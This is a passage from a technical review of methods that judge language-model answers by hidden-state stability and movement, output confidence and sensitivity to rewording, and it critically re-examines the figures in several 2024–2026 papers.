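Comparing groups of questions gives the opposite result, with a higher mean δ_TCB in the less accurate group. With the original prompts, the ambiguous MMLU questions had a mean of 1,983 and an accuracy of 40%, while the questions that the paper classes as very confident had a mean of 771.5 and an accuracy of 90%. GSM8K showed the same pattern, with means of 3,412.8 at 35% accuracy and 2,407.0 at 85%. This is especially surprising because a question counted as very confident only if its δ_TCB was above a threshold. A few extreme values could be responsible, since a single value of 49,450 among 25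 questions would add 1,978 to their mean.

Liu and colleagues describe this table as "illustrative of observed trends", and some of its figures contradict each other. For the ambiguous MMLU questions, it gives a mean logit margin of 1.5 and a mean effective vocabulary of 1.01. At a margin of 1.5, the second most likely token is 22% as likely as the first, so the effective vocabulary is at least 1.42. A mean margin of 1.5 likewise requires a mean effective vocabulary of at least 1.42, so the two figures can't both be averages over the same predictions. The table is therefore weak evidence for or against δ_TCB.

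### Stable wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also tested eight versions of a prompt for one GSM8K problem. Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and has earned $60 from 12 trees, and the model must calculate the average number of branches he trimmed per tree, which is 20. Seven versions include the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week. The researchers measured δ_TCB just before the first token of the final answer. The table shows six of the versions.

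| Prompt | Correct? | δ_TCB | Effective vocabulary | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, algebra examples | Yes | 8.20 | 1.54 | 3.25 |
| Remark added | No | 46.97 | 1.04 | 5.23 |
| Remark, told to act as a mathematician | No | 62.14 | 1.03 | 5.98 |
| Remark, told to use algebra | No | 10.38 | 1.33 | 3.62 |
| Remark, told to use algebra, near-identical example | No | 103.87 | 1.02 | 5.55 |
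| Remark, told to use algebra, no examples | No | 49,450.23 | 1.00 | 11.29 |

The model gave a wrong answer to all seven versions that included the remark, and each wrong answer had a higher δ_TCB than the correct one. Someone who chose a prompt by δ_TCB alone would have picked the version without examples. When Liu and colleagues revise prompts, they avoid this by also requiring accuracy, but accuracy can only be measured on questions with known answers.

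They argue that the result reveals wrong predictions that are hard to change, and that accuracy and ordinary confidence scores would miss this. The output probabilities do show it, though accuracy does not. For the wrong answer, the logit margin of 11.29 means the top token is about 80,000 times as likely as the next one, compared with 26 times for the correct answer. Sorting all eight versions by effective vocabulary gives the same order as sorting them by δ_TCB, except for one swapped pair, so the embedding distances added very little on this problem.

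Some of the values may be high because they were measured after the model had written out its reasoning, when it usually assigns high probability to the final number, even if the reasoning is unsound.

Stability therefore shares perplexity's main weakness as a sign of correctness. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) warns that a change in training can reverse the relation between confidence and correctness. Liu and colleagues also found high, steady δ_TCB values when a model was stuck in a repetition loop. Before the loop, δ_TCB dropped sharply at several steps, often just as the probability of the second most likely token jumped, so the probabilities at each step would show such moments too.

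### The exact distance to a different token

For a shift in the last hidden state, one can calculate exactly how far the top token is from losing its place. Token k stays ahead of token j as long as the gap between their logits is positive. A shift changes this gap by (w_k − w_j) · Δh, so the shortest shift that closes it points straight from w_k towards w_j. Its length is the gap divided by the distance between the two embeddings. The smallest such value over all competitors is the distance to a change of top token:

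r = minⱼ (z_k − zⱼ) / ‖w_k − wⱼ‖

The token that could most easily replace the top prediction may not be the second most likely one. If the second most likely token is 2 behind in logits and its embedding is 0.5 away from the top token's, replacing the top token requires a shift of 4 in the hidden state. A third token that is 3 behind but has an embedding 1 away requires a shift of only 3. The logit gaps can be calculated from the output probabilities, but the required shift also depends on the embedding distances.

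The table compares r with δ_TCB for the earlier examples, with ε = 1. In the two-token cases, the embeddings are a distance of 1 apart.

| Prediction | δ_TCB | Shift that removes the top token's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Two tokens, 0.90 and 0.10 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Two tokens, 0.99 and 0.01 | 71 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 equally likely tokens | 32 | 0 |

In every case, the top token can change well within the supposedly safe distance, partly because a tolerance of 1 is too large. Going from probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to an even split is a Euclidean change of only 0.69, so the top token can change before the tolerance is reached. From an even split between two tokens, moving probability from one to the other changes the distribution by at most 0.71.

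The other reason is that δ_TCB assumes the probabilities keep changing at their initial rate. That rate is about 25 times as high when the top token's probability is 0.50 as when it is 0.99, so the change speeds up as that probability falls toward 0.50. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), which studies how another type of language model chooses tokens, makes the general point that a sensitivity estimate valid only for small shifts can't justify conclusions about larger ones. A smaller ε would make δ_TCB more accurate as a limit on small changes in probability, but wouldn't change how it ranks predictions.

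The wrong answer about Felix also looks less extreme when measured by exact distance. The δ_TCB values of the most stable wrong answer and the correct one differ by a factor of about 6,000, but the wrong answer is only about 3.5 times as far from changing if the relevant embeddings are about equally far apart in both cases.

r and δ_TCB also respond differently when every output embedding doubles in length. All the logits double, so the model still chooses the same token for every hidden state, and r stays the same because the gaps and the distances grow by the same factor. But the probability of 0.90 in the table rises to 0.988, and δ_TCB rises from 7.9 to 29. Part of δ_TCB therefore reflects how sharp a model's probabilities are, so a difference in δ_TCB between two models could come from sharpness rather than stability.

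The exact distance applies to only one token, but a user usually wants to know whether a whole answer would change. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) shows that the corresponding boundary between whole answers is impossible to compute in practice, because it requires comparing every possible sequence with every other. A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

The distance r also applies only to the worst direction, and an actual disturbance may go in another. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random shift typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Half of all random shifts would widen a particular gap, and the rest would typically have to be about 64 times as long as the shortest possible shift to close it.

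A direct test of a stability measure would disturb a model and count how often its predictions change. Liu and colleagues did not do this with hidden states. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) came closer, for a different stability margin, by adding random noise to the embeddings of the input tokens. As the noise grew, a model trained to keep a larger margin deteriorated less than one with ordinary training.

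In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 72 cases in which rewriting a multiple-choice question had made Qwen3-32B change a correct answer to a wrong one. At layer 54 of 64, they moved the hidden state halfway back towards its value for the original wording. This restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases. Random shifts of the same length did so in only 2.8%, so the effect depended largely on the direction of the shift.

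Knowing the direction of a shift at an earlier layer may not be enough to predict whether the answer will change. Hu and colleagues estimated how much of the logit margin a rewrite would use up from the shift it caused halfway through the model. This estimate predicted wrong answers less well than the original margin alone. They assumed that the shift's effect on the logits would stay proportional to its size, but later layers can enlarge, shrink or redirect a shift.

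## Hidden-state movement across layers and tokens

δ_TCB describes the hidden state at one layer and one step. Other measures follow hidden states as they change during a single generation, and turn the amount or direction of that change into a score for the answer. Their inventors hope that the route a model takes to an answer shows something that its final probabilities don't, such as whether it worked the answer out or guessed. Researchers can compute these scores without any answers marked right or wrong. The tests so far concern correctness rather than robustness.

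### From layer to layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. At each layer, the method averages the hidden states of all the tokens in the output. This gives a chain of vectors from h₀, the input embedding, to h_L at the last layer. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the method computes the size of the change and the angle between the two vectors:

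M(l) = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

A(l) = arccos( hₗ₊₁ · hₗ / (‖hₗ₊₁‖ ‖hₗ‖) )

There are two ways to combine these. CoE-R divides each size and each angle by its value for a direct jump from h₀ to h_L, then subtracts the angles from the sizes:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σₗ ( M(l)/M_direct − A(l)/A_direct )

CoE-C treats each change as an arrow of length M(l) at angle A(l), joins the arrows end to end, and divides the straight-line distance from start to finish by L. Higher scores should indicate correct answers because, according to *STEP* (2026), the hidden states of correct answers tend to move further through the layers and in a steadier direction.

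The table shows two invented routes with two changes each. Both run from (1, 0) to (0, 2), so the direct jump has a size of 2.24 and an angle of 90°.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 2) |
| Sizes | 1.00 and 1.41 | 1.00 and 3.16 |
| Angles | 45° and 45° | 45° and 135° |
| CoE-R | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| CoE-C | 1.21 | 1.66 |

For a one-token answer, the two routes would give identical output probabilities because they end at the same hidden state, so perplexity can't distinguish them. The CoE scores can, but they rank the routes in opposite orders. Route A has the higher CoE-R because it turns less, while route B has the higher CoE-C because it is longer.

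*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) tested both scores on seven open models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.68 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.73 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Maximum probability, the top token's probability averaged over the whole output, reached only 0.54 and 0.52. Maximum probability did better with three Qwen3 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It scored 0.59–0.64, while CoE-R scored 0.29–0.42, so correct answers usually had a lower CoE-R than incorrect ones. Averaging over thousands of tokens may have weakened the signal, but that alone would not bring the AUROC below 0.5.

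*Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) scores each token separately, using the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the last layer's. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way. In the paper's examples, the similarity fluctuated more in the early layers and approached 1 more slowly when the prediction was uncertain.

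Their method finds the layer τ where the curve of similarities bends most sharply, starting the search at layer 10. It then computes a stability score and a convergence score for each token. The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to τ. The convergence score is the average rise in similarity per layer from τ to the last layer, L. The method weights the two scores equally and combines them across tokens using the attention weights of a head that attends broadly.

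The convergence score is simpler than it looks. The rises from layer to layer add up to the total rise, and the last layer's similarity to itself is always 1, so with s_τ for the similarity at layer τ:

convergence = (1 − s_τ) / (L − τ)

An indirect approach after τ therefore scores the same as a direct one. The score can also contradict the observation it is based on, by giving lower confidence to a token that has nearly settled than to one that is further from settling. If τ is layer 20 of 32, a token with a similarity of 0.9 at that layer scores 0.008, and one with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.058.

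The combined method still did well in tests with Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On Natural Questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for SAR, the best of six baselines. But the baselines didn't include the perplexity or maximum probability of a single answer. Vashurin and colleagues found that such simple scores often do as well as sampling on short answers, so this result doesn't show that hidden states work better than output probabilities.

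It is also unclear why the method works. On the question-answering dataset CoQA with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.51 and convergence alone 0.47, but together they reached 0.77. Two scores that are nearly useless alone can combine into a good one if their errors cancel, but Bu and colleagues don't show that this happens here. They also report correlations of only 0.01 to 0.14 between their score and semantic entropy, and take this as a sign that the two capture different aspects of uncertainty. But two scores that both separate right answers from wrong ones should correlate somewhat for that reason alone, so correlations this low also need an explanation.

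### From token to token

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for signs of internal movement in the output probabilities. At each step, they take the 50 likeliest next tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. They compare this distribution P with the previous step's distribution Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

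The JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) if they have no tokens in common. Adding the entropy of P gives the instability at that step, and the output's score is the highest instability at any step.

A shift in the full distribution requires a minimum change in the last hidden state. Let D again be the largest distance between two output embeddings. If the hidden state changes by Δh, the gap between any two logits changes by at most D‖Δh‖. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then limits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions to D²‖Δh‖²/8 in either direction. The JSD is at most a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, so it can't exceed D²‖Δh‖²/16. Turning this around gives:

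‖Δh‖ ≥ 4√JSD / D

For example, a JSD of 0.25 requires a hidden-state change of at least 2/D. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem for this purpose, but it sets a maximum change for a given JSD rather than a minimum, because it states that the JSD is at least a constant times ‖Δh‖². That constant can be close to zero when the model is nearly certain. The minimum change holds only approximately for distributions cut to 50 tokens.

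But hidden states have to change from token to token, because each one predicts a different word. In the phrase "as a matter of fact", a model may give "of" a probability of 0.99 and then give "fact" 0.99. Both predictions are confident, yet the JSD between them is close to its maximum. This probably explains why JSD did so poorly by itself when Chen and colleagues tested how well their scores detected wrong answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROC was 0.511 for the highest JSD, 0.650 for the highest entropy and 0.657 for the two together (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.76), so adding JSD to entropy made little difference.

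On larger test sets with six models, the combined score had AUROCs of 0.64–0.71 on GSM8K and 0.57–0.68 on HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from several passages. The comparisons don't include perplexity or maximum probability. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, the AUROC was 0.05, so correct answers almost always had higher instability than incorrect ones. But only about 8 of the 300 answers were correct, which is too few to say much about this reversal.

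Chen and colleagues also argue that early and late instability mean different things. They divided 100 outputs by where instability peaked.

| Position of the peak | Outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 0.46 |
| Second quarter | 29 | 0.35 |
| Second half | 14 | 0.14 |

They call early instability corrective, because the model has time to recover, and late instability destructive. When they looked only at the first 50 tokens, accuracy also fell with later peaks, from 0.54 for the earliest to 0.28 for the latest. This partly answers the objection that a model simply runs out of tokens after a late peak.

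These figures don't show that the models corrected errors, though. Every output has a peak in instability somewhere, even if the model made no mistakes along the way. If the model is uncertain only about how to start its solution, the peak comes early, and such outputs should be more accurate than ones where problems arise halfway through. The group with late peaks is also small, with only 2 correct answers out of 14. The timing of the peak seems to carry some information, but showing that early instability helps would require evidence that models changed wrong intermediate results into right ones.

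### Across layers and tokens

Furuya and Tanimura first mapped how much hidden states changed at each layer and token position. In the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, the changes tended to be larger in correct outputs than in wrong ones. This difference was clearest late in the output. For changes between tokens, it extended over many of the higher layers, but for changes between neighbouring layers, it extended over only a few layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, the differences were small throughout.

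They turned this pattern into a score, Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition (StALT). With h(t, l) for the hidden state at token t and layer l, the score for an output of T tokens is:

StALT = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ Σₗ W(t, l) · ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

The weights W(t, l) come from applying softmax to the sizes of the changes between neighbouring layers, ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖. Softmax exaggerates differences, so if two layers change by 20 and 30, the second gets more than 99.99% of their joint weight. In practice, StALT measures how far the hidden state moves between tokens at one layer, the one that changes the current token's hidden state most. Selecting only that layer gave nearly identical AUROCs.

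Furuya and Tanimura report AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR in each cell of their main results. FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted when the cutoff is set to accept 95% of the correct ones, so lower is better. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the accuracy of the accepted answers as the cutoff loosens. An uninformative score has an AUPR equal to the model's overall accuracy, so a high AUPR can be misleading. The table shows some of the results, including those for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that the researchers split into STEM and other subjects.

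| Score | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro STEM, Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro non-STEM, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.83 / 0.55 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.61 / 0.69 |
| Maximum probability | 0.77 / 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.88 / 0.41 |
| Perplexity | 0.22 / 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.28 / 0.99 / 0.46 | 0.28 / 1.00 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.87 / 0.36 |
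| Entropy | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.86 / 0.43 |
| CoE-R | 0.52 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.97 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.94 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.77 / 0.56 |
| StALT | 0.84 / 0.57 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.89 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.87 / 0.45 |

The perplexity row is much more likely to reflect a sign error than a real effect. Taken literally, it means that wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than correct ones. A different convention can't explain this, because the paper states that it reversed the sign of perplexity so that higher scores would mean more confidence. But perplexity and maximum probability are closely related, and their AUROCs add up to between 0.98 and 1.01 in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. A sign error would produce sums near 1, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72.

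All five exceptions involve gpt-oss-20b, and they fit the same explanation. The printed AUROCs for its perplexity are 0.58–0.65, which would become 0.35–0.42 if subtracted from 1. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had independently measured 0.33 for the same model's perplexity on GSM8K. So low perplexity probably accompanied wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b but not from the other models, whose low figures look like an error in the table. The low CoE scores can't have the same cause, because the same formula gave 0.29 for one model and 0.73 for another on the same problems.

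With the sign corrected, perplexity performs about as well as maximum probability for every model except gpt-oss-20b. StALT has a modest advantage over both. For the five reasoning models, its AUROC was higher than that of maximum probability in 19 of 25 comparisons, equal in two and lower in four. Its lead disappeared on the non-STEM questions for the two larger Qwen3 models, perhaps because those questions depend more on recalling facts. For the two models without long reasoning, most of its AUROCs were close to 0.5.

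A simpler score, which counts tokens and treats shorter outputs as more likely to be correct, matched or beat StALT in 16 of the 25 comparisons, including all ten with SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b. To check that StALT was not just measuring length, Furuya and Tanimura grouped outputs of similar length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. They report this check for one model on one dataset. Part of the remaining signal may come from question difficulty, as *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) found for predictors trained on hidden states.

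StALT is also hard to compare between settings. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems slightly raised its accuracy on those problems but steadily lowered StALT. On GPQA-Diamond, switching on the model's reasoning mode made it much more accurate but also lowered StALT. A developer who used StALT to choose between versions of a model could therefore pick the less accurate one.

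### From turn to turn

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, follow an AI agent through a conversation. At each turn, they record the hidden state hₜ at a middle layer, at the last token of the latest input and before the agent acts. The change since the previous turn is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. Their temporal curvature is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖)

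The first measure is 1 if the hidden state keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and −1 if it reverses. The second, the variance slope, is positive when the hidden states spread out as the conversation goes on.

The researchers tested six combinations of model and task, covering mathematics, programming and simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six, failed conversations had lower average curvature than successful ones, by 0.03 to 0.15. Successful conversations had a higher variance slope, though the difference was not statistically significant for the two airline combinations.

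Liang and colleagues interpret negative curvature as a sign that the model's reasoning has reversed direction, but it can also have other causes. If the hidden state jumped at random around a fixed point, the average curvature would be about −0.5, because a step back tends to follow a step away from the centre. The hidden state also depends on what the user or a software tool has just written, so messages that alternate between two kinds could make it move back and forth without any fault in the reasoning.

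They then used curvature to decide when the agent should reason at length before acting. On τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent reasoned at length on the first two turns and afterwards whenever κ fell below a threshold. The table averages success rates over two Qwen3 models and the two kinds of business.

| When the agent reasons at length | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
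| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Always | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then at low curvature | 39.4% |
| First two turns, then at high variance slope | 38.1% |

The paper's main reported gain, from 24.1% to 39.6%, is for the better of the two triggers in each setting, compared with never reasoning at length. Most of that gain comes from the first two turns, before either measure is available. The curvature trigger adds 4.5 percentage points, with thresholds between −0.10 and −0.20 that vary by setting.

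The variance-slope result casts doubt on the explanation for even this smaller gain. The second trigger fires when the slope is high, which was typical of successful conversations, yet it helps almost as much as the curvature trigger. Perhaps extra reasoning at intervals is useful almost regardless of what triggers it. Liang and colleagues report no comparison with random timing or with a trigger based on output probabilities, either of which would help settle this.

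### Error or useful revision

Movement has opposite meanings in these methods. Bu and colleagues treat early fluctuation as evidence against an answer, while Chen and colleagues treat instability as a warning unless it comes early. Furuya and Tanimura associate larger changes with successful reasoning. They disagree partly because their methods measure different things. A hidden state can settle smoothly through the layers at every token and still change a lot from one token to the next.

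The disagreement remains even when the measure and the questions are the same. Furuya and Tanimura also scored answers by the average hidden-state change between tokens, without weighting the layers. On GSM8K, this score had an AUROC of 0.82 with Qwen3-4B but 0.33 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so more movement went with correct answers in the first model and wrong answers in the second.

On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, larger changes in the direction of the hidden state between successive tokens predict a correct answer about as well as StALT does, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.84. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the size of the changes matters more than their direction, because the cosine similarity between successive tokens' hidden states had an AUROC of only 0.17. But cosine similarity is high when the direction barely changes, so the score has to be reversed to reward larger changes, which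 gives the 0.83.

Movement has no fixed meaning because its measures are the same in both directions. If a model revises its answer from 42 to 40, the distance between the two hidden states and the JSD between the two predictions are the same as if it had revised 40 to 42, so neither measure can distinguish a correction from a new mistake. Movement can predict correctness only if a model's revisions usually help or usually hurt, which depends on the model and the task. Computing the score requires no marked answers, but a developer would need some to find out whether more movement makes a correct answer more or less likely.

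## Which signals predict that an answer survives rewording

Researchers can measure robustness directly by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. This takes many queries, so a signal that predicted robustness from a single answer would be useful. Some researchers propose using output confidence as that signal. Others measure how much hidden states change from one wording to another.

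### How often answers change

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA, which is difficult, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that overlapped too much with the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks in 92–98% of cases. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

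Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual answers changed much more often. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. For up to 47%, at least two wordings gave different results. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall accuracy because some paraphrases make a right answer wrong while others make a wrong answer right.

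Some of the changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. On factual questions, the possible results are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of SimpleQA questions right in their original wording and 6.8% by majority result, and the two results differed for 21.8% of questions. At most 15.9% of questions (9.1% plus 6.8%) can have moved into or out of "correct", so at least 5.9% moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". The measure also does not count cases in which one wrong answer replaces another.

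Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that poor scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They gave seven models 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and answer format. One common way of scoring multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities of the options and ignores what the model would actually write. Scored like this, Gemma-2 9B had an accuracy between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for this second method. That is impossible with 12 templates and such a small standard deviation, so it is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

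This kind of scoring may explain some of the large formatting effects that Liu and colleagues cite. However, Hua and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the questions or the order of solved examples, so their result doesn't settle the older findings on example order. Rewording the question also had a larger effect in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), where it lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC by 6 to 10 points.

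Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA-Diamond, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues take the agreement across all templates on the other 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. Agreement was highest on SimpleQA, at 88%, but questions that the model gets wrong with every template also count as agreement. The model they tested there, GPT-4.1-mini, got only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

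The two studies are therefore compatible. Better scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy, which matters when comparing models, but many individual answers still change when the question is reworded. Those changes affect anyone who asks a question once and relies on the reply.

### Confidence and sensitivity to prompts

Confident answers should be more robust because it takes a larger change in the logits to reverse them. Suppose rewording a question reduces the gap between the top two logits by 1. This changes the answer when the top two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49, a logit gap of 0.02, but not when they are 0.90 and 0.10, a gap of 2.2. Confidence should therefore predict robustness as long as rewording shifts the gap by roughly similar amounts on different questions.

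*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that token probabilities are related to how well answers survive rewording. It tested three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, asking each question with 12 prompts. It defined a question's sensitivity as the share of prompt pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If 11 of the 12 answers are right, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, so the sensitivity is 0.17. If six are right, it is 0.55. In all three models, the average probability of the top token was highest for the least sensitive questions and lower for more sensitive ones.

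The evidence from Zhuo and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence. They show the relation in a bar chart but report no correlation or AUROC. They also averaged confidence over the same 12 prompts they used to measure sensitivity, so their result doesn't show how well the confidence of one answer would predict the other 11. Easy questions probably explain part of the relation, since models tend to answer them both confidently and consistently. Because their sensitivity measure depends on correctness, a question the model gets wrong with every prompt counts as perfectly robust.

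A model's overall ability is a poor guide to its robustness. On the programming problems in HumanEval, GPT-4o had an average accuracy of 80% and a prompt sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama3-70B had 71% and 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o often solved hard problems with some prompts and failed with others, whereas the Llama model tended to fail with all of them. Adding just one solved example to the prompt made all four Qwen1.5 models they tested less sensitive.

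The study by Hu and colleagues gives better evidence for confidence as a predictor, because they measured the logit margin on the original question alone and used it to predict errors.

Simhi and colleagues added an introduction to questions a model could answer, and the model then gave some wrong answers with high confidence. This is the strongest evidence against using confidence to predict whether an answer survives rewording, because the probability of these answers would not have warned a user that removing the introduction would change them. The introduction added content as well as changing the wording, so a plain paraphrase may cause fewer such failures.

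Asking the model directly seems less promising. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced a dataset for predicting the effects of small changes to a prompt, argues that models can write variations of a prompt but can't tell which will work best. The confidence that models state in words is fairly stable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), it had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the researchers changed the prompt that asks for the answer, and 0.913 when they changed the prompt that asks for the confidence. But stable confidence doesn't show that the answer is stable, since a model could state 90% confidence in Paris for one wording and 90% in Lyon for the next.

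### Perplexity and rounding errors

The clearest test of perplexity itself involves a much smaller disturbance than rewording: differences in how a computer rounds numbers. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, studied speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by using a fast method to propose several tokens at once and the main model to check them. With exact arithmetic and greedy decoding, this produces the same text the main model would have written alone. But because computers round numbers, doing the same calculation in a different order can produce slightly different logits. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, and all later tokens are then generated from different preceding text.

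Koziev and colleagues tested Orthrus, which adds speculative decoding to Qwen3-1.7B. They compared its output with the ordinary model's on 1,190 prompts from 12 areas. They limited each response to 128 new tokens and counted a match only if every token was identical. They also used Qwen3-1.7B to compute each response's perplexity, so this measure is output perplexity or very close to it. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits.

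| Number format | Exact matches | Mean perplexity of matching responses | Mean perplexity of diverging responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 45% | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| FP16 | 87% | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| FP32 | 100% | – | – |

Matching responses had lower perplexity than non-matching ones in both 16-bit formats. Their average perplexity was higher in FP16 than in BF16 because FP16's smaller rounding errors let more uncertain responses match. A second version of Orthrus, which the researchers trained themselves, gave almost the same figures.

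Short responses and easy tasks could have produced the link between low perplexity and exact matches. Under BF16, 88% of English grammar corrections matched exactly, compared with 11% of English poems. Koziev and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that also included response length and subject area. For the original Orthrus under BF16, the coefficient for log-perplexity was −8.10 (95% confidence interval −10.50 to −5.71). By this estimate, a response with a 50% chance of an exact match at a perplexity of 1.11 would have about a 24% chance at 1.28. The link was weaker under FP16, but its confidence interval still excluded zero.

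This is good evidence that responses with lower perplexity are more stable under tiny numerical changes, but it covers only one small model, and perplexity may not be the best predictor even for that model. If the top two candidates for one token in a 128-token response are nearly tied and all the other tokens are certain, the perplexity is only about 1.005, yet rounding could easily change the response. The smallest gap between the top two logits at any token should detect that case, but the researchers didn't test it.

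Requiring an exact match is also much stricter than requiring the same answer. In one example, the ordinary model wrote that fluoride may "create damage" and Orthrus wrote that it may "cause damage". Speculative decoding did not systematically lower scores on GSM8K, HumanEval or an instruction-following test. The result doesn't carry over directly to paraphrases, because rewording can change the hidden state far more than rounding does, and in directions related to the question's meaning.

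### Following one fact through several wordings

Internal measures could help if they showed how a model responds to different wordings. Liu and colleagues selected prompts using both δ_TCB and accuracy, and those prompts withstood small changes better. But the improvement may not be due to δ_TCB alone, and δ_TCB describes only a single prompt. A more direct approach is to compare the hidden states that different versions of a question produce.

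In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how hidden states changed as they added up to 15 pieces of text to TruthfulQA questions. They report that internal changes and false answers increased together in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about rewording because some of the added text was flawed or misleading. The error rates also started at 78% or more, which left little room for an increase. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine distance between the original and later hidden states roughly halved as they added irrelevant text, even as the error rate rose from 90% to 100%.

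There may also be a measurement error. From the seventh addition onwards, the reported average similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers is 0.8228 for all six models when the added text is relevant, and 0.8119 when it is irrelevant. Six different models are very unlikely to produce averages that match to four decimal places. One likely explanation is that the researchers' software scored the added text, which was the same for every model, along with or instead of the answers.

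*Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design that keeps the meaning of the question fixed. Its benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems). The items are varied by paraphrase, format, context and language, giving 76,766 queries, or about 17 per item. Twenty people checked that the variations kept the same meaning and answer. The researchers tested 16 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

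Their first measure, latent state stability (LSS), follows one item:

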